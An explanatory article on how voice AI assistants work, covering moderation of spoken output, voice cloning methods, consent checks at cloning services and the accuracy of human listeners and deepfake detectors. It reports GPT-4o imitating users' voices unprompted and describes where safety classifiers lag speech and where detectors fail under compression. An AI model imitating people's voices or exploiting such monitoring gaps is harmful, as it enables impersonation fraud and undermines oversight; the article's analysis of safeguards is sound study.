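# What changes in misuse and oversight when an AI assistant speaks aloud

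## How does a spoken conversation with an AI assistant work?

A voice assistant is software that takes spoken requests and answers them aloud. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa made voice assistants familiar in the 2010s, mainly for short commands such as setting a timer. Since 2023, companies have combined speech with large language models, the systems behind text chatbots, so people can now talk with an assistant at length on almost any subject. OpenAI's ChatGPT has used three voice designs in that time: its first voice mode, introduced in September 2023; Advanced Voice Mode, introduced in the summer of 2024; and a version built around a new model, GPT-Live, introduced on July 8, 2026. Its successor, GPT-Live-1.1, began rolling out on October 15 with more natural accents and new voices, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

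OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. Voice is a conversation, whereas Dictation turns a recorded message into text that the user can edit and send like any typed message (OpenAI, *Voice Dictation*). OpenAI did not give separate figures for the two, so the number of people who hold spoken conversations is smaller by an unknown amount. Zhang and McDonald (2026) reported in *How OpenAI delivers low-latency voice AI at scale* that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in May, which means roughly one user in six speaks to it through features of either kind.

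Misuse means harm that someone does with or through the assistant, such as having it place fraudulent calls or playing a command to somebody else's device. Oversight means the ability of providers, users and authorities to see what the assistant does and correct it. Providers run automatic checks and review records, users reread a conversation or refuse an action, and regulators and courts demand records and order changes. All of them need something to inspect, which with chatbots has mostly been text. How much text a spoken conversation produces, and when, depends on the assistant's design.

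Suppose a user says: "Please cancel my Thursday appointment, not the Tuesday one."

### The cascaded pipeline

In a cascaded pipeline, a speech recogniser turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes the reply and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, with a transcription model similar to Whisper, OpenAI's open-source speech recogniser, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT chatbot now allows users to use voice and pictures* (2023). Once the user stops speaking, the language model receives the transcript much as if the user had typed it.

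Only the user's speech and the assistant's spoken reply are audio. The steps between them use text, so the provider can check the transcript before the language model gets it and the reply before the synthesiser voices it. It can use the same checks as for typed chat. The usual tool is a moderation classifier, a model that labels content as allowed or disallowed so that a system can block, steer or report it. If the provider holds the reply until the classifier has finished, the user never hears the disallowed part.

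The pipeline's drawbacks are delay and lost information. Uberti and Malkani (2026), two OpenAI engineers, explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that each model waits for the one before it and that the text drops cues such as tone and pacing. OpenAI still offers the pipeline under the name Standard. Agora, a vendor of real-time communication services, timed it in July 2026 and found that a turn took about five seconds.

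Transcripts also contain mistakes. Engineers score them by word error rate, the number of words wrongly substituted (S), dropped (D) or added (I), divided by the number of words actually spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The example request has nine words. If the recogniser writes "and" where the user said "not", it makes one substitution, so the word error rate is 1/9, or about 11 percent. Dropping the word "the" gives the same rate. But the first error turns one cancellation into two, while the second doesn't change the meaning. A low average rate is therefore weak evidence that the recogniser transcribed the important words correctly.

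Still, even a faulty transcript in a cascaded pipeline accurately records what the language model acted on. Someone who later investigates why the assistant cancelled both appointments can find the cause in the text.

### The turn-based speech-to-speech model

A speech-to-speech model is a single model that takes in audio and produces audio without needing text in between. OpenAI built Advanced Voice Mode on GPT-4o, which it trained end to end on text, images and sound. The model could respond to audio in as little as 232 milliseconds and took 320 on average, which OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares to human response time in conversation.

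In this design the model receives the stress the user put on "not" as well as the word, along with the user's accent and voice and any traffic noise outside. The same recording could support speaker verification (checking whether a speaker is who they claim to be) or speaker identification (working out who an unknown speaker is). OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify people by voice.

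Conversation still proceeded in orderly, rather stiff turns. A tiny separate model, the turn detector, guessed from silence when the user had finished, and the large model could start work only after that. A user who paused after "Thursday appointment" might get an answer before reaching "not the Tuesday one". In 2 hours and 36 minutes of talk between six people and Advanced Voice Mode, *Talking Turns* (2025), a benchmark of conversational timing, found too few murmured acknowledgements from the model, and too few interruptions by either side, to analyse.

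An assistant can respond to the user's audio with audio of its own without producing any text, so a provider that wants to read the conversation must transcribe it separately. OpenAI transcribed both sides, ran its existing moderation classifier over the transcripts, and blocked the output in certain high-severity categories. The transcript of the user's speech is no longer the model's input, so it can differ from what the model recognises. For example, the transcription software may write "and" where the speech model correctly recognises "not", so that the assistant cancels one appointment while the transcript shows a request to cancel two. The transcript can also be correct when the model misinterprets the audio. A reviewer who needs to know what the user said therefore has to go back to the audio.

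A transcript omits some things, such as whose voice the assistant is using. OpenAI allows ChatGPT to use only a fixed set of preset voices. Voice cloning, which means using a recording of a particular person to produce new speech that sounds like them, would not change the words in the transcript. To guard against it, OpenAI used a classifier that compared the audio with the chosen preset voice while the model was still generating speech, and the system blocked the output if they did not match.

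### The full-duplex model with delegation

GPT-Live removes the turn detector. It is a full-duplex speech-to-speech model, which means it listens and speaks at the same time instead of taking turns. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares full-duplex conversation to a telephone and turn-taking to a walkie-talkie. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or call a tool. If the user hesitates after "Thursday appointment", it can stay silent or say "mhmm". In Agora's test, Advanced Voice Mode mistook 22 of 60 false-interruption probes for real interruptions, while GPT-Live mistook one. However, GPT-Live was slower to stop speaking when interrupted, and it sometimes joined in when people were talking to each other.

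The voice model looks up the appointment through delegation, which means it hands a harder task to another model while it keeps the conversation going. At launch this backend model was GPT-5.5; since September 9 OpenAI (2026) has let ChatGPT Voice use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. When the call begins, a server opens a session with the backend model and loads the conversation so far, to save time later. When the user asks for the cancellation, the voice model says something like "let me look", and the backend model works with the calendar and returns the result for the voice model to speak.

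Much of the system's strength on hard questions comes from this delegation. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, OpenAI measured 75.2 percent for GPT-Live-1 at its high reasoning setting and 0.7 percent for Advanced Voice Mode. Delegation also restores a text stage in the middle of the system, where checks can be applied. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) states that delegated work keeps the safeguards of the model that does it. But the voice model may handle reassurance, small talk and simple advice itself, and for these the provider relies on that model's training and on monitoring the live exchange.

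Developers who build their own products on GPT-Live can let backend results go straight back to the voice model or route them through their own application, which may correct, redact or discard them first. The voice model may still word an approved result differently, because OpenAI trained it to paraphrase what it receives. An application can also monitor the transcript and, if a request breaks its rules, instruct the voice model to drop the subject. Neither that instruction nor an interruption by the user stops backend work that is already running. In the example, if the user cuts in with "wait, stop", the speech stops, but the cancellation may still go through unless the application blocks it separately.

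ChatGPT partly addresses this with an on-screen check. When an action on the web or a phone needs the user's approval, a prompt appears, and the user must approve or decline it on the screen. Spoken approval does not count, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* help page.

The live exchange is continuous sound, but parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still work on separate user and assistant messages, so a server divides the overlapping speech into messages after it occurs. Uberti and Malkani describe how the server uses partial transcripts and timing to infer who has the floor. The newest message is provisional, and its wording, timing and even its speaker can change as more audio arrives. Once one side has held the floor long enough, the server makes the message final. An "mm hmm" from the assistant while the user is talking may never become a separate message. Finalizing messages too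 early fragments the record, but waiting delays every feature that depends on the transcript.

OpenAI therefore also checks input and output while the sound is playing. When the system detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources in text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call.

### Why conversational speed limits checking

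A check can either hold back the audio until it finishes or run while the audio plays. Holding back the audio adds the check's running time to the gap before every reply. A check of 300 milliseconds would have nearly doubled GPT-4o's average response time, and Zhang and McDonald note that people notice delay immediately, as awkward pauses and clipped interruptions. Running the check during playback adds no delay, but the user hears words that have not yet been cleared. At 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking pace, a check that lags by two seconds lets five words out. Many harmful sentences are also hard to recognise until they are nearly complete, so a system that acts early will cut off harmless ones.

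Text chatbots also show their answers piece by piece, and their providers also have to judge unfinished sentences. Speech makes this harder because a pause that a reader would tolerate would sound like a fault on a call, and because the provider cannot take back a sentence that someone has heard, whereas it can remove a paragraph from a screen.

The 2024 response times are also no longer a good guide to how long users wait. GPT-Realtime-2, a speech-to-speech model that OpenAI released to developers in May 2026, took 1.12 seconds to produce its first audio at minimal reasoning and 2.33 seconds at high reasoning, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. Agora found that GPT-Live was only 205 milliseconds faster than Advanced Voice Mode at the median, with a larger improvement in consistency. These measurements start and stop at different points, so they cannot be used to rank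 the systems. They suggest that developers will accept a delay of a second or more for a better answer, which makes it harder to argue that there is no time for a safety check.

Delegation gives some of that time back. The voice model can keep talking while an application reviews a backend result, so a check at that point need not cause silence. Uberti and Malkani concede that the model can't fill an arbitrarily long delay, but it is far easier to check an appointment cancellation in time than a spoken remark.

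### What other providers offer

The French laboratory Kyutai presented a full-duplex model, Moshi, in 2024, before OpenAI built one. The chip maker Nvidia released PersonaPlex, an open-weights model based on Moshi, in January 2026. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, had also paired a conversational model with a reasoning model in the background. Google's Gemini Live API processes continuous streams of audio, images and text, and ByteDance's SeedRealtime is a full-duplex model that also handles video, according to *OmniVChat* (2026), a research paper on audio-visual dialogue. Alibaba's real-time Qwen model starts to speak about one second after it receives a spoken request, according to the company's own measurements in *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026).

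In late October 2026, ChatGPT's settings still listed the older designs, Advanced and Standard, alongside Live, depending on the user's plan and region. Live does not support video or screen sharing, so a user who wants to show the assistant something through the phone's camera has to switch to Advanced, which uses a turn detector.

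## How is a voice cloned, and what stops an assistant from doing it?

A speech-to-speech model takes in the user's voice as well as the words and produces speech, which is most of what voice cloning requires. Whether an assistant copies people's voices therefore depends more on how the provider trains the model and which voices the provider allows in its output than on what the technology can do.

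### Separating the words from the voice

Any recording of speech contains both what someone said and how that person sounds. *An Overview of Voice Conversion and its Challenges* (2020) explains that software able to represent the two separately can change the speaker without changing the words. Voice conversion, the older technique, takes the words from one recording and the voice from another, as *Voice Conversion for Stuttered Speech, Instruments, Unseen Languages and Textually Described Voices* (2023) describes. Text-to-speech cloning needs only a recording of the voice, because typed text or a language model's reply supplies the words.

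Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) shows how a current system clones a voice. The software first turns audio into codes, numbers that stand for short stretches of sound. One version produces 16 codes for every 80 milliseconds of audio, so a three-second sample becomes about 600 codes. The first code in each set of 16 mainly captures the content, and the other 15 add acoustic detail, rhythm, stress and intonation. The model learned from more than five million hours of speech to predict which codes should follow for a given text.

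A short sample can steer that prediction in two ways. The system can compress the sample into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice, and feed it to the model during generation. Or it can give the model the sample and its transcript as an example, and the model continues with the new text in the same voice. Qwen Team found that the second method preserves prosody better.

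Neither method involves retraining the model for each new person. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) says the same of Voice Engine, the company's own cloning model. Voice Engine starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the result is close to how the speaker in a 15-second sample would say the text. Learning how voices differ is the slow and expensive part, and it happens once, in advance.

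The separation of speaker from content is incomplete. *Speaker Disentanglement of Speech Pre-trained Model Based on Interpretability* (2025) reports that representations expected to hold only content still hold traces of the speaker. Methods that remove the speaker more thoroughly also lose linguistic detail and cause pronunciation errors. An assistant's developer therefore can't delete the user's voice at the input and keep everything else, and wouldn't want to, because tone and emphasis are much of the reason for using a speech-to-speech model.

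### How much audio a clone needs

Researchers usually score a clone with speaker-recognition software. The software computes one embedding for the clone (a) and another for a real recording of the person (b), and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A score of 1 means the two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. Scores from different papers are not comparable, because they depend heavily on the recognition program used. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) scored one system with three such programs and got 0.944, 0.866 and 0.766. Scores within a single paper do show how much a longer sample helps.

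*RSE-TTS* (2026) tested samples of about 3, 6, 12 and 24 seconds from 30 speakers. Mean similarity rose with sample length, from 0.378 to 0.448, 0.518 and 0.569. The test probably overstates similarity for the shorter samples, since one auxiliary embedding always came from the full 24 seconds. *Alania-2* (2026), which describes a Turkish system, tested only four speakers and found that similarity rose from 0.56 with five seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With a full minute, the system produced largely unintelligible speech. The cleanest 20 seconds of a recording gave a closer copy than the first 20.

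Human listeners notice less difference. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), they rated similarity at 3.87 for two-second samples and 4.02 for six-second samples, on the usual five-point scale, with almost no further gain at eight seconds. In *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (Guan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), 20 native English speakers compared clones from five systems with the reference recordings and gave average ratings between 3.95 and 4.17 out of 5. Those were short clips of one person speaking, so the ratings are little evidence of how well a clone stays convincing in a long conversation.

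*Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS* (2026) lengthened the voice sample from 30 seconds to 30 minutes and found that the similarity of timbre, the basic sound of the voice, hardly changed. Speech rate, emphasis and intonation did move closer to the speaker's, with the best results at around ten minutes. On this evidence, a few seconds of clean speech are enough for a fair likeness and half a minute for most of the timbre, but copying the way someone talks takes minutes.

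*MiniMax-Speech* (2025) reports that, in software comparisons, its clones scored about as close to the reference recording as genuine recordings of the same person, and closer still when the model also received the sample as an example. A higher score doesn't mean a clone sounds more like the person than a genuine recording does, because the clone may also reproduce the room and mood of the reference recording, whereas a second genuine recording will usually differ in both.

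### When GPT-4o answered in the user's voice

While testing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI observed rare instances in which the model imitated the user's voice without being asked. The company did not publish how often this happened or explain the cause.

The way cloning works suggests how GPT-4o could have copied a user's voice without being asked. OpenAI told the model which preset voice to use by placing a sample of that voice in the system message, the instructions that precede a conversation. The user's speech then enters the same input, so the model has two voices to draw on. If it continues the wrong one, it clones the user's voice. A rule against requests to copy a voice would not have been enough to prevent this, because the user made no such request.

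OpenAI's first safeguard was training. In the audio stage of post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from raw data, every example of an ideal answer used the voice in the system message. OpenAI had created the preset voices with voice actors. This training makes the model less likely to speak in another voice but cannot rule it out.

The second safeguard was the classifier that compared the assistant's speech with the chosen preset voice. It ran separately from GPT-4o, so it could catch a wrong voice that training had failed to prevent. When it flagged a mismatch, the system ended the conversation, though the user might already have heard a moment of the wrong voice.

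### What the classifier's scores mean

OpenAI reported two measures for the classifier. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of real deviations that set off an alarm:

precision = correct alarms / all alarms

recall = correct alarms / all real deviations

The classifier's precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about four in every hundred alarms in English interrupted a conversation in which the voice was correct. Its recall was 1.0 in both groups, so it missed none of the deviations in the test.

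The test material included speech in the other preset voices, recordings of real people, and clips in which the model had copied a voice from its input. These clips matter most because they contain the failure OpenAI had observed. The result is good evidence that the classifier recognises that failure.

The result is weaker evidence that the classifier never misses, because OpenAI did not publish the number of clips. If a classifier catches all of n deviations, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That is 3 percent for 100 clips and 0.3 percent for 1,000. The calculation also assumes that the clips resemble real use. OpenAI counted only the deviations it judged "meaningful". Users who sound like the preset voice would be hard for any classifier of this type, and OpenAI gave no separate result for them.

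Precision is even harder to carry over to real use, because it depends on how common deviations are. If the test contained 1,000 deviations and 1,000 normal conversations, a precision of 0.96 would mean about 42 false alarms. If only one real conversation in 10,000 contained a deviation, the same false-alarm rate would cut off more than 400 normal conversations for each genuine case. The rate could be far lower if the test used a different mix, and it can't be calculated from the published figures. OpenAI acknowledged, though, that the system disconnected more conversations than necessary when people spoke languages other than English.

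OpenAI also did not report how the classifier performed against someone trying to fool it. More than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a system misbehave, examined GPT-4o, and impersonation was among their subjects, but the precision and recall figures come from the company's own collection of clips.

### GPT-Live and custom voices

OpenAI has published less about GPT-Live. Internal and external red teamers tested the model without the checks that surround it, and ran their first round before it had received any safety training. OpenAI reports that they found the model's behavior on voice cloning and impersonation "policy-compliant by default", and that it focused its own work on other problems, such as sexual content and self-harm.

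That is partly reassuring, because if the model itself declines to copy voices, the product does not depend entirely on a classifier to stop it. But OpenAI did not state how many attempts the red teamers made or what methods they used, and it gave no new precision or recall figures. At launch, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT, which has nine preset voices, includes safeguards against imitating real people, but it did not describe those safeguards.

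Developers who build on GPT-Live have more choice. According to OpenAI's developer guide, they can create a custom voice from a recording or from a written description, and the conditions for each are quite different.

Cloning from a recording is open only to eligible customers, who must apply through the sales team. The customer uploads two recordings of the same person. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence declaring that they own the voice and consent to a synthetic copy. The service rejects the recording if the speaker departs from the script. The second is the sample, which for GPT-Live must contain at least five seconds of actual speech. The service uses speaker verification to reject the sample if its speaker does not match the first recording. An organisation can create at most 20 voices this way.

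Any customer of the developer service can create a voice from a description, such as a warm adult voice with a Scottish accent, without a recording or anyone's consent. OpenAI forbids children's voices and requests to imitate a named person, a public figure or a fictional character. A description holds far less information than even a few seconds of audio, so a close copy of a private person's voice seems unlikely. But OpenAI warns that these voices are not guaranteed to be unique, and a chance resemblance would not trigger a consent check.

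OpenAI also requires developers to tell listeners that the speech is AI-generated. Neither that rule nor the voice restrictions prevent every kind of impersonation, because a caller using a preset voice can still claim to be from a bank.

The preset-only rule in ChatGPT is OpenAI's policy for that product and not a general property of voice assistants. xAI, the company behind the Grok assistant, lets customers in the United States, except in Illinois, clone a voice from an uploaded clip and use it immediately in its voice-agent service. According to xAI's *Custom Voices* documentation, clips can be up to two minutes long, each voice is private to the customer's team, and only enterprise customers can create voices through the programming interface.

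### Cloning services and downloadable models

OpenAI developed its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, in late 2022, well before it set these rules, and used it to produce the preset voices for ChatGPT's first voice mode. In March 2024, OpenAI announced in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* that it would show the model to a small group of partners but not release it widely, because of the potential for misuse. Some of these partners worked with people who had lost their speech. All of them needed the original speaker's explicit consent, had to disclose that the voice was synthetic, and could not let individual users create their own voices.

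OpenAI argued at the time that any broad release should include a check that the original speaker knowingly added the voice, and a "no-go" list to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. The 2026 consent recording now provides the check. The developer guide contains no such list, although the consent check makes one less necessary for voices cloned from recordings.

Companies that specialise in voice cloning were already offering the same capability to the public. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a review of free or cheap services. The organisation's director of technology policy described the method to a US Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025). The researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice with each service, using publicly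 available audio, and succeeded easily with four of the six.

| Company | Check on the speaker's consent | Details needed for an account |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick-box or similar declaration | More than a name and email address |
| Lovo | Tick-box or similar declaration | Name, email address or both |
| PlayHT | Tick-box or similar declaration | Name, email address or both |
| Speechify | Tick-box or similar declaration | Name, email address or both |
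| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Name, email address or both |
| Resemble AI | Recording made in real time | More than a name and email address |

NBC Miami reported that the researchers also easily bypassed Resemble AI's check, leaving Descript's as the only somewhat effective one. A recording requirement helps only if the service can tell a live speaker from played-back or synthetic speech. Descript made unauthorised cloning harder but collected so little information about its customers that it would have struggled to trace anyone who got past its check. ElevenLabs collected more information but hardly checked consent.

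Brookman recommended closing both gaps by having the speaker read a unique script and collecting the customer's credit card details. He also proposed that services block the voices of influential people and flag phrases common in fraud. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out that the review was small, relied partly on companies' own reports and did not get answers from all of them. The review is also more than a year and a half old, so individual companies may have changed their practices. It still shows that in early 2025 several well-known services required only a ticked box before letting customers clone a stranger's voice.

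A company that offers voice cloning as a service can tighten its rules later, but one that releases a model for download mostly gives up that option. Microsoft has done both. Its paid cloning service requires a recording in which the speaker states their name and acknowledges which company will use the synthetic voice. On August 25, 2025, Microsoft also released VibeVoice-TTS, an open model that can produce up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. It removed the code eleven days later. Microsoft wrote in *VibeVoice* (2025) that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose, but did not specify how.

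By then other people had made copies. Microsoft itself still offered the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of one version in July 2026, in its *VibeVoice* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Removing the code signalled disapproval and made the model less convenient to use, but it could not stop people from using it.

Other developers have released cloning models with no intention of withdrawing them. Qwen Team published Qwen3-TTS in January 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. Cloning also doesn't require an especially large model. Guan and colleagues built one with about 0.7 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of a leading chatbot. They recommend that anyone releasing it document consent and consider safeguards such as an audio watermark, a hidden signal in the generated audio that software can detect.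 But once people can run and alter a model on their own computers, such safeguards depend largely on their cooperation.

### Do restrictions on assistants matter if open tools exist?

One argument against restricting an assistant's voices is that it mainly inconveniences honest developers, since others can use a free model to clone a voice. Qwen Team measured higher speaker similarity for its free model than for the commercial systems of MiniMax and ElevenLabs in all ten languages it tested. The model can begin to speak in about a tenth of a second. Someone with modest technical skill could use it as the last stage of a cascaded pipeline and hold a conversation in a cloned voice, regardless of what OpenAI allows in ChatGPT.

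Brookman's answer is that most wrongdoers do what is easiest. In the vast majority of the cases he described to the Senate, they used commercially available AI tools, often free or very cheap, rather than building their own. For example, a political consultant and a magician used ElevenLabs to clone Joe Biden's voice for automated calls that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's 2024 primary.

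Evidence that offenders used finished tools instead of building their own doesn't show that they avoided open models, since a downloadable model is also a finished tool. Four of the six services asked for little more than a ticked box, so offenders had no reason to look further. Their behaviour in those years therefore doesn't show what they would do if every convenient service checked consent properly. Some would give up and others would switch, but nobody has measured the proportions.

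There are better reasons for the restriction. It protects ChatGPT's users from unexpectedly hearing the assistant speak in their own voice, whether or not open cloning tools exist. It also keeps cloning out of a widely used product that already combines fluent conversation, web search and the ability to take actions. An offender who has to assemble those parts needs more time and skill than one who only has to ask. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can also monitor use, close accounts and change the rules quickly. Microsoft could not do any of this for copies of VibeVoice.

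These are reasons to expect less casual and accidental cloning, but they don't protect against a determined impersonator. OpenAI didn't claim they did when it held back Voice Engine. In the same announcement, it urged banks to phase out voice authentication, whether or not it ever released the model.

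## Can people or software tell a cloned voice from a real one?

A determined impersonator can get hold of a cloned voice, so protection depends on whether the listener, or software on the line, notices it. A listener may need to judge whether a voice belongs to a particular person, or whether it is human at all. Researchers test these judgments separately because a clone can sound perfectly human but like a stranger, or like the right person but slightly mechanical.

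### Do listeners take a clone for the same person?

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs' instant cloning tool. They then played pairs of clips, most of them a few seconds long, to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person had spoken both, without mentioning that some voices were synthetic. The median listener answered "same person" for 100 percent of pairs when both clips were real and came from one speaker, 83 percent when one clip was a clone of the other speaker, and 11 percent when the clips came from two different people with similar voices.

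Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, put the same question to 1,290 listeners, using the voices of 100 public figures and a newer cloning system, Cartesia Sonic 3. Listeners accepted a clone as the same person in 59 percent of their answers, compared with only 69 percent for two real recordings of one person. The recordings came from interviews and podcasts, where a person's microphone and manner change from one occasion to the next, whereas Barrington and colleagues' speakers had all answered a list of prompts in one web application. People are used to a familiar voice sounding different on a bad line or during a cold, so they also excuse differences in a clone.

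In 78 percent of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener did not correctly name the first speaker, so the results mostly concern unfamiliar voices. Knowing a voice well, as a mother knows her daughter's, might help a listener hear what is wrong with a clone or might make her quicker to accept it, and neither experiment shows which.

### Do listeners notice that a voice is synthetic?

Barrington and colleagues played single clips to a second group of 300 people and asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated. Participants correctly identified 67 percent of the real voices and 61 percent of the clones, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing, and they did better with longer clips.

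In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) compared cloned voices with generic AI voices, which don't copy a particular person. They ran three experiments, each with 50 British residents, using single sentences from 40 human speakers, 40 clones of those speakers and 40 generic voices.

| Voices in the experiment | Human voices called human | Clones called human | Generic AI voices called human |
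|---|---|---|---|
| Human and generic | 81% | – | 41% |
| Human and clones | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

A listener who calls everything human would score perfectly on the human voices, so psychologists use a measure that separates the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of giving one answer:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

In the second experiment, listeners called 62% of the human voices and 58% of the clones human. To calculate d′, a measure of how well listeners told the two apart, each share is converts into standard deviations on a normal curve and the second is subtracted from the first. A d′ of zero means that listeners could not tell the two apart. These shares give a d′ of about 0.10, and the average across individual listeners was also 0.10. For the generic voices in the first experiment, the average was 1.30. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and background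 noise from all the recordings, which may have taken away some clues.

Good clones made listeners doubt real voices. The human recordings were identical in all three experiments, but listeners called 81 percent of them human when the alternative was a generic voice and 62 percent when it was a clone. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, think the same thing is happening more widely. In their online game, 1,768 people judged clips that included fakes from 138 systems. Accuracy on fakes was 71 percent, close to the 73 percent in a 2021 version of the game, but accuracy on real speech had dropped from 73 to 64 percent. Different recordings may explain part of the drop, because two of the three collections that supplied the real clips in 2026 did not exist in 2021. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detectors.

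People's confidence in their judgment of a voice is a poor guide to whether they are right. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, played Lavan's human voices and clones to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who got 54 percent right. The listeners rated their confidence at 3.8 out of 5 on average, and their ratings did slightly worse than chance at separating their correct answers from their mistakes. With photographs of faces, more confident answers were more likely to be correct.

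Practice helps people detect cloned voices a little at most. Müller and Choong's players, who saw the right answer after every clip, scored 67 percent in their first five rounds and 71 percent after more than fifteen, but the rise may only reflect weaker players giving up sooner. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech without making their answers more accurate.

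Most of these experiments used neutral sentences. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the openings of scam calls, spoken by two people and two generic AI voices, and its listeners got only 37.5 percent right. With 22 listeners and four voices, the test was too small to show that people do worse than guessing, but the scam wording clearly did not make them accurate. Across these experiments, all the listeners who had to spot synthetic speech knew that some of the clips were fake. Someone who answers the telephone has no such warning, but can ask the caller questions, which no participant could do.

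### What a deepfake detector measures

A deepfake detector is software that estimates whether a recording or call contains synthetic speech. It converts the sound into numbers, such as the energy at each frequency or the internal output of a large speech model, and combines them into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Developers train it on examples of real and synthetic speech, so the score reflects how closely a recording resembles the synthetic examples. The score does not indicate who is speaking or whether the caller is honest.

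Lowering a detector's threshold for calling a recording fake catches more fakes but also flags more real recordings. To compare detectors with a single number, researchers often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real recordings wrongly flagged. At that threshold, a detector with an equal error rate of 4 percent misses 4 of every 100 fakes and flags 4 of every 100 real recordings.

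The main academic test of detection software is ASVspoof, a series of public challenges. *ASVspoof 5* (2024) describes the latest edition, which has crowdsourced attacks, compressed audio and many more speakers than earlier editions. A detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reached an equal error rate of 3.60 percent on that edition. The rate for individual generators ran from 0.48 to 7.74 percent, and the worst case matters more to a fraudster than the average because fraudsters can choose their generator.

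### Why accuracy falls outside the laboratory

Detectors that did almost perfectly on older tests failed on fakes that people had encountered online. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages, most of it from social media posts that users had flagged as suspicious in 2024. They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50. Three freely available detectors that had scored 0.99 or 1.00 on their original tests scored 0.43, 0.53 and 0.58 on the new audio.

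Retraining on part of the collection raised the best of the three to 86 percent accuracy, close to the 89 percent of the best commercial product. The commercial figure is probably too high, because when the team could not trace a clip to its source, it labelled the clip fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed and there were audible signs of fakery.

Commercial detectors have since caught up with newer generators, at least on clean recordings. A leaderboard run by the company Podonos tests them on speech from about 25 current systems and keeps the answers secret. In May 2026, two of the eight detectors on it were at least 95 percent accurate; by October 29, 13 of 28 were. Nine of the 11 downloadable detectors scored between 48 and 63 percent, close to guessing. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) report these figures in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection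 Benchmark*. Their employer took first place, with three errors in 4,524 clips. The clips averaged five seconds, and the real ones came from three well-known public collections, which vendors may also have used for training. The leaderboard is good evidence that fresh training data fixes much of the problem with new generators, but weak evidence of how well detectors work on noisy calls.

Background sound hides the traces that detectors rely on. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, even the retrained detectors were about 8 percent less accurate with background noise and 18 percent less accurate with background music. In *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026) tested mixtures in which either the speech or the background could be fake. The detectors found fake backgrounds more easily than fake speech, largely because the speech was of a kind absent from their training data.

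Telephone networks degrade the sound more. A traditional call carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, and a codec, the software that compresses the sound, discards more detail. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) explains that detectors trained on studio recordings rely on subtle cues that codecs distort or erase. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a detector's error rate on recordings collected online rose from 8 to 25 percent under the heaviest conventional compression.

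Compression also leads detectors to mistake real speech for fake. A detector in *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) caught nearly every fake in ASVspoof 5, and its errors came from genuine speech that had gone through a codec. Some newer codecs make this worse because they rebuild the sound with a neural network, much as a voice generator does, and a detector can learn to treat any trace of that process as a sign of forgery. Internet calls alter speech further, for example through noise suppression. *RTCFake* (Xue, Yi and colleagues, 2026) provides about 600 hours of test recordings sent through Zoom and other platforms.

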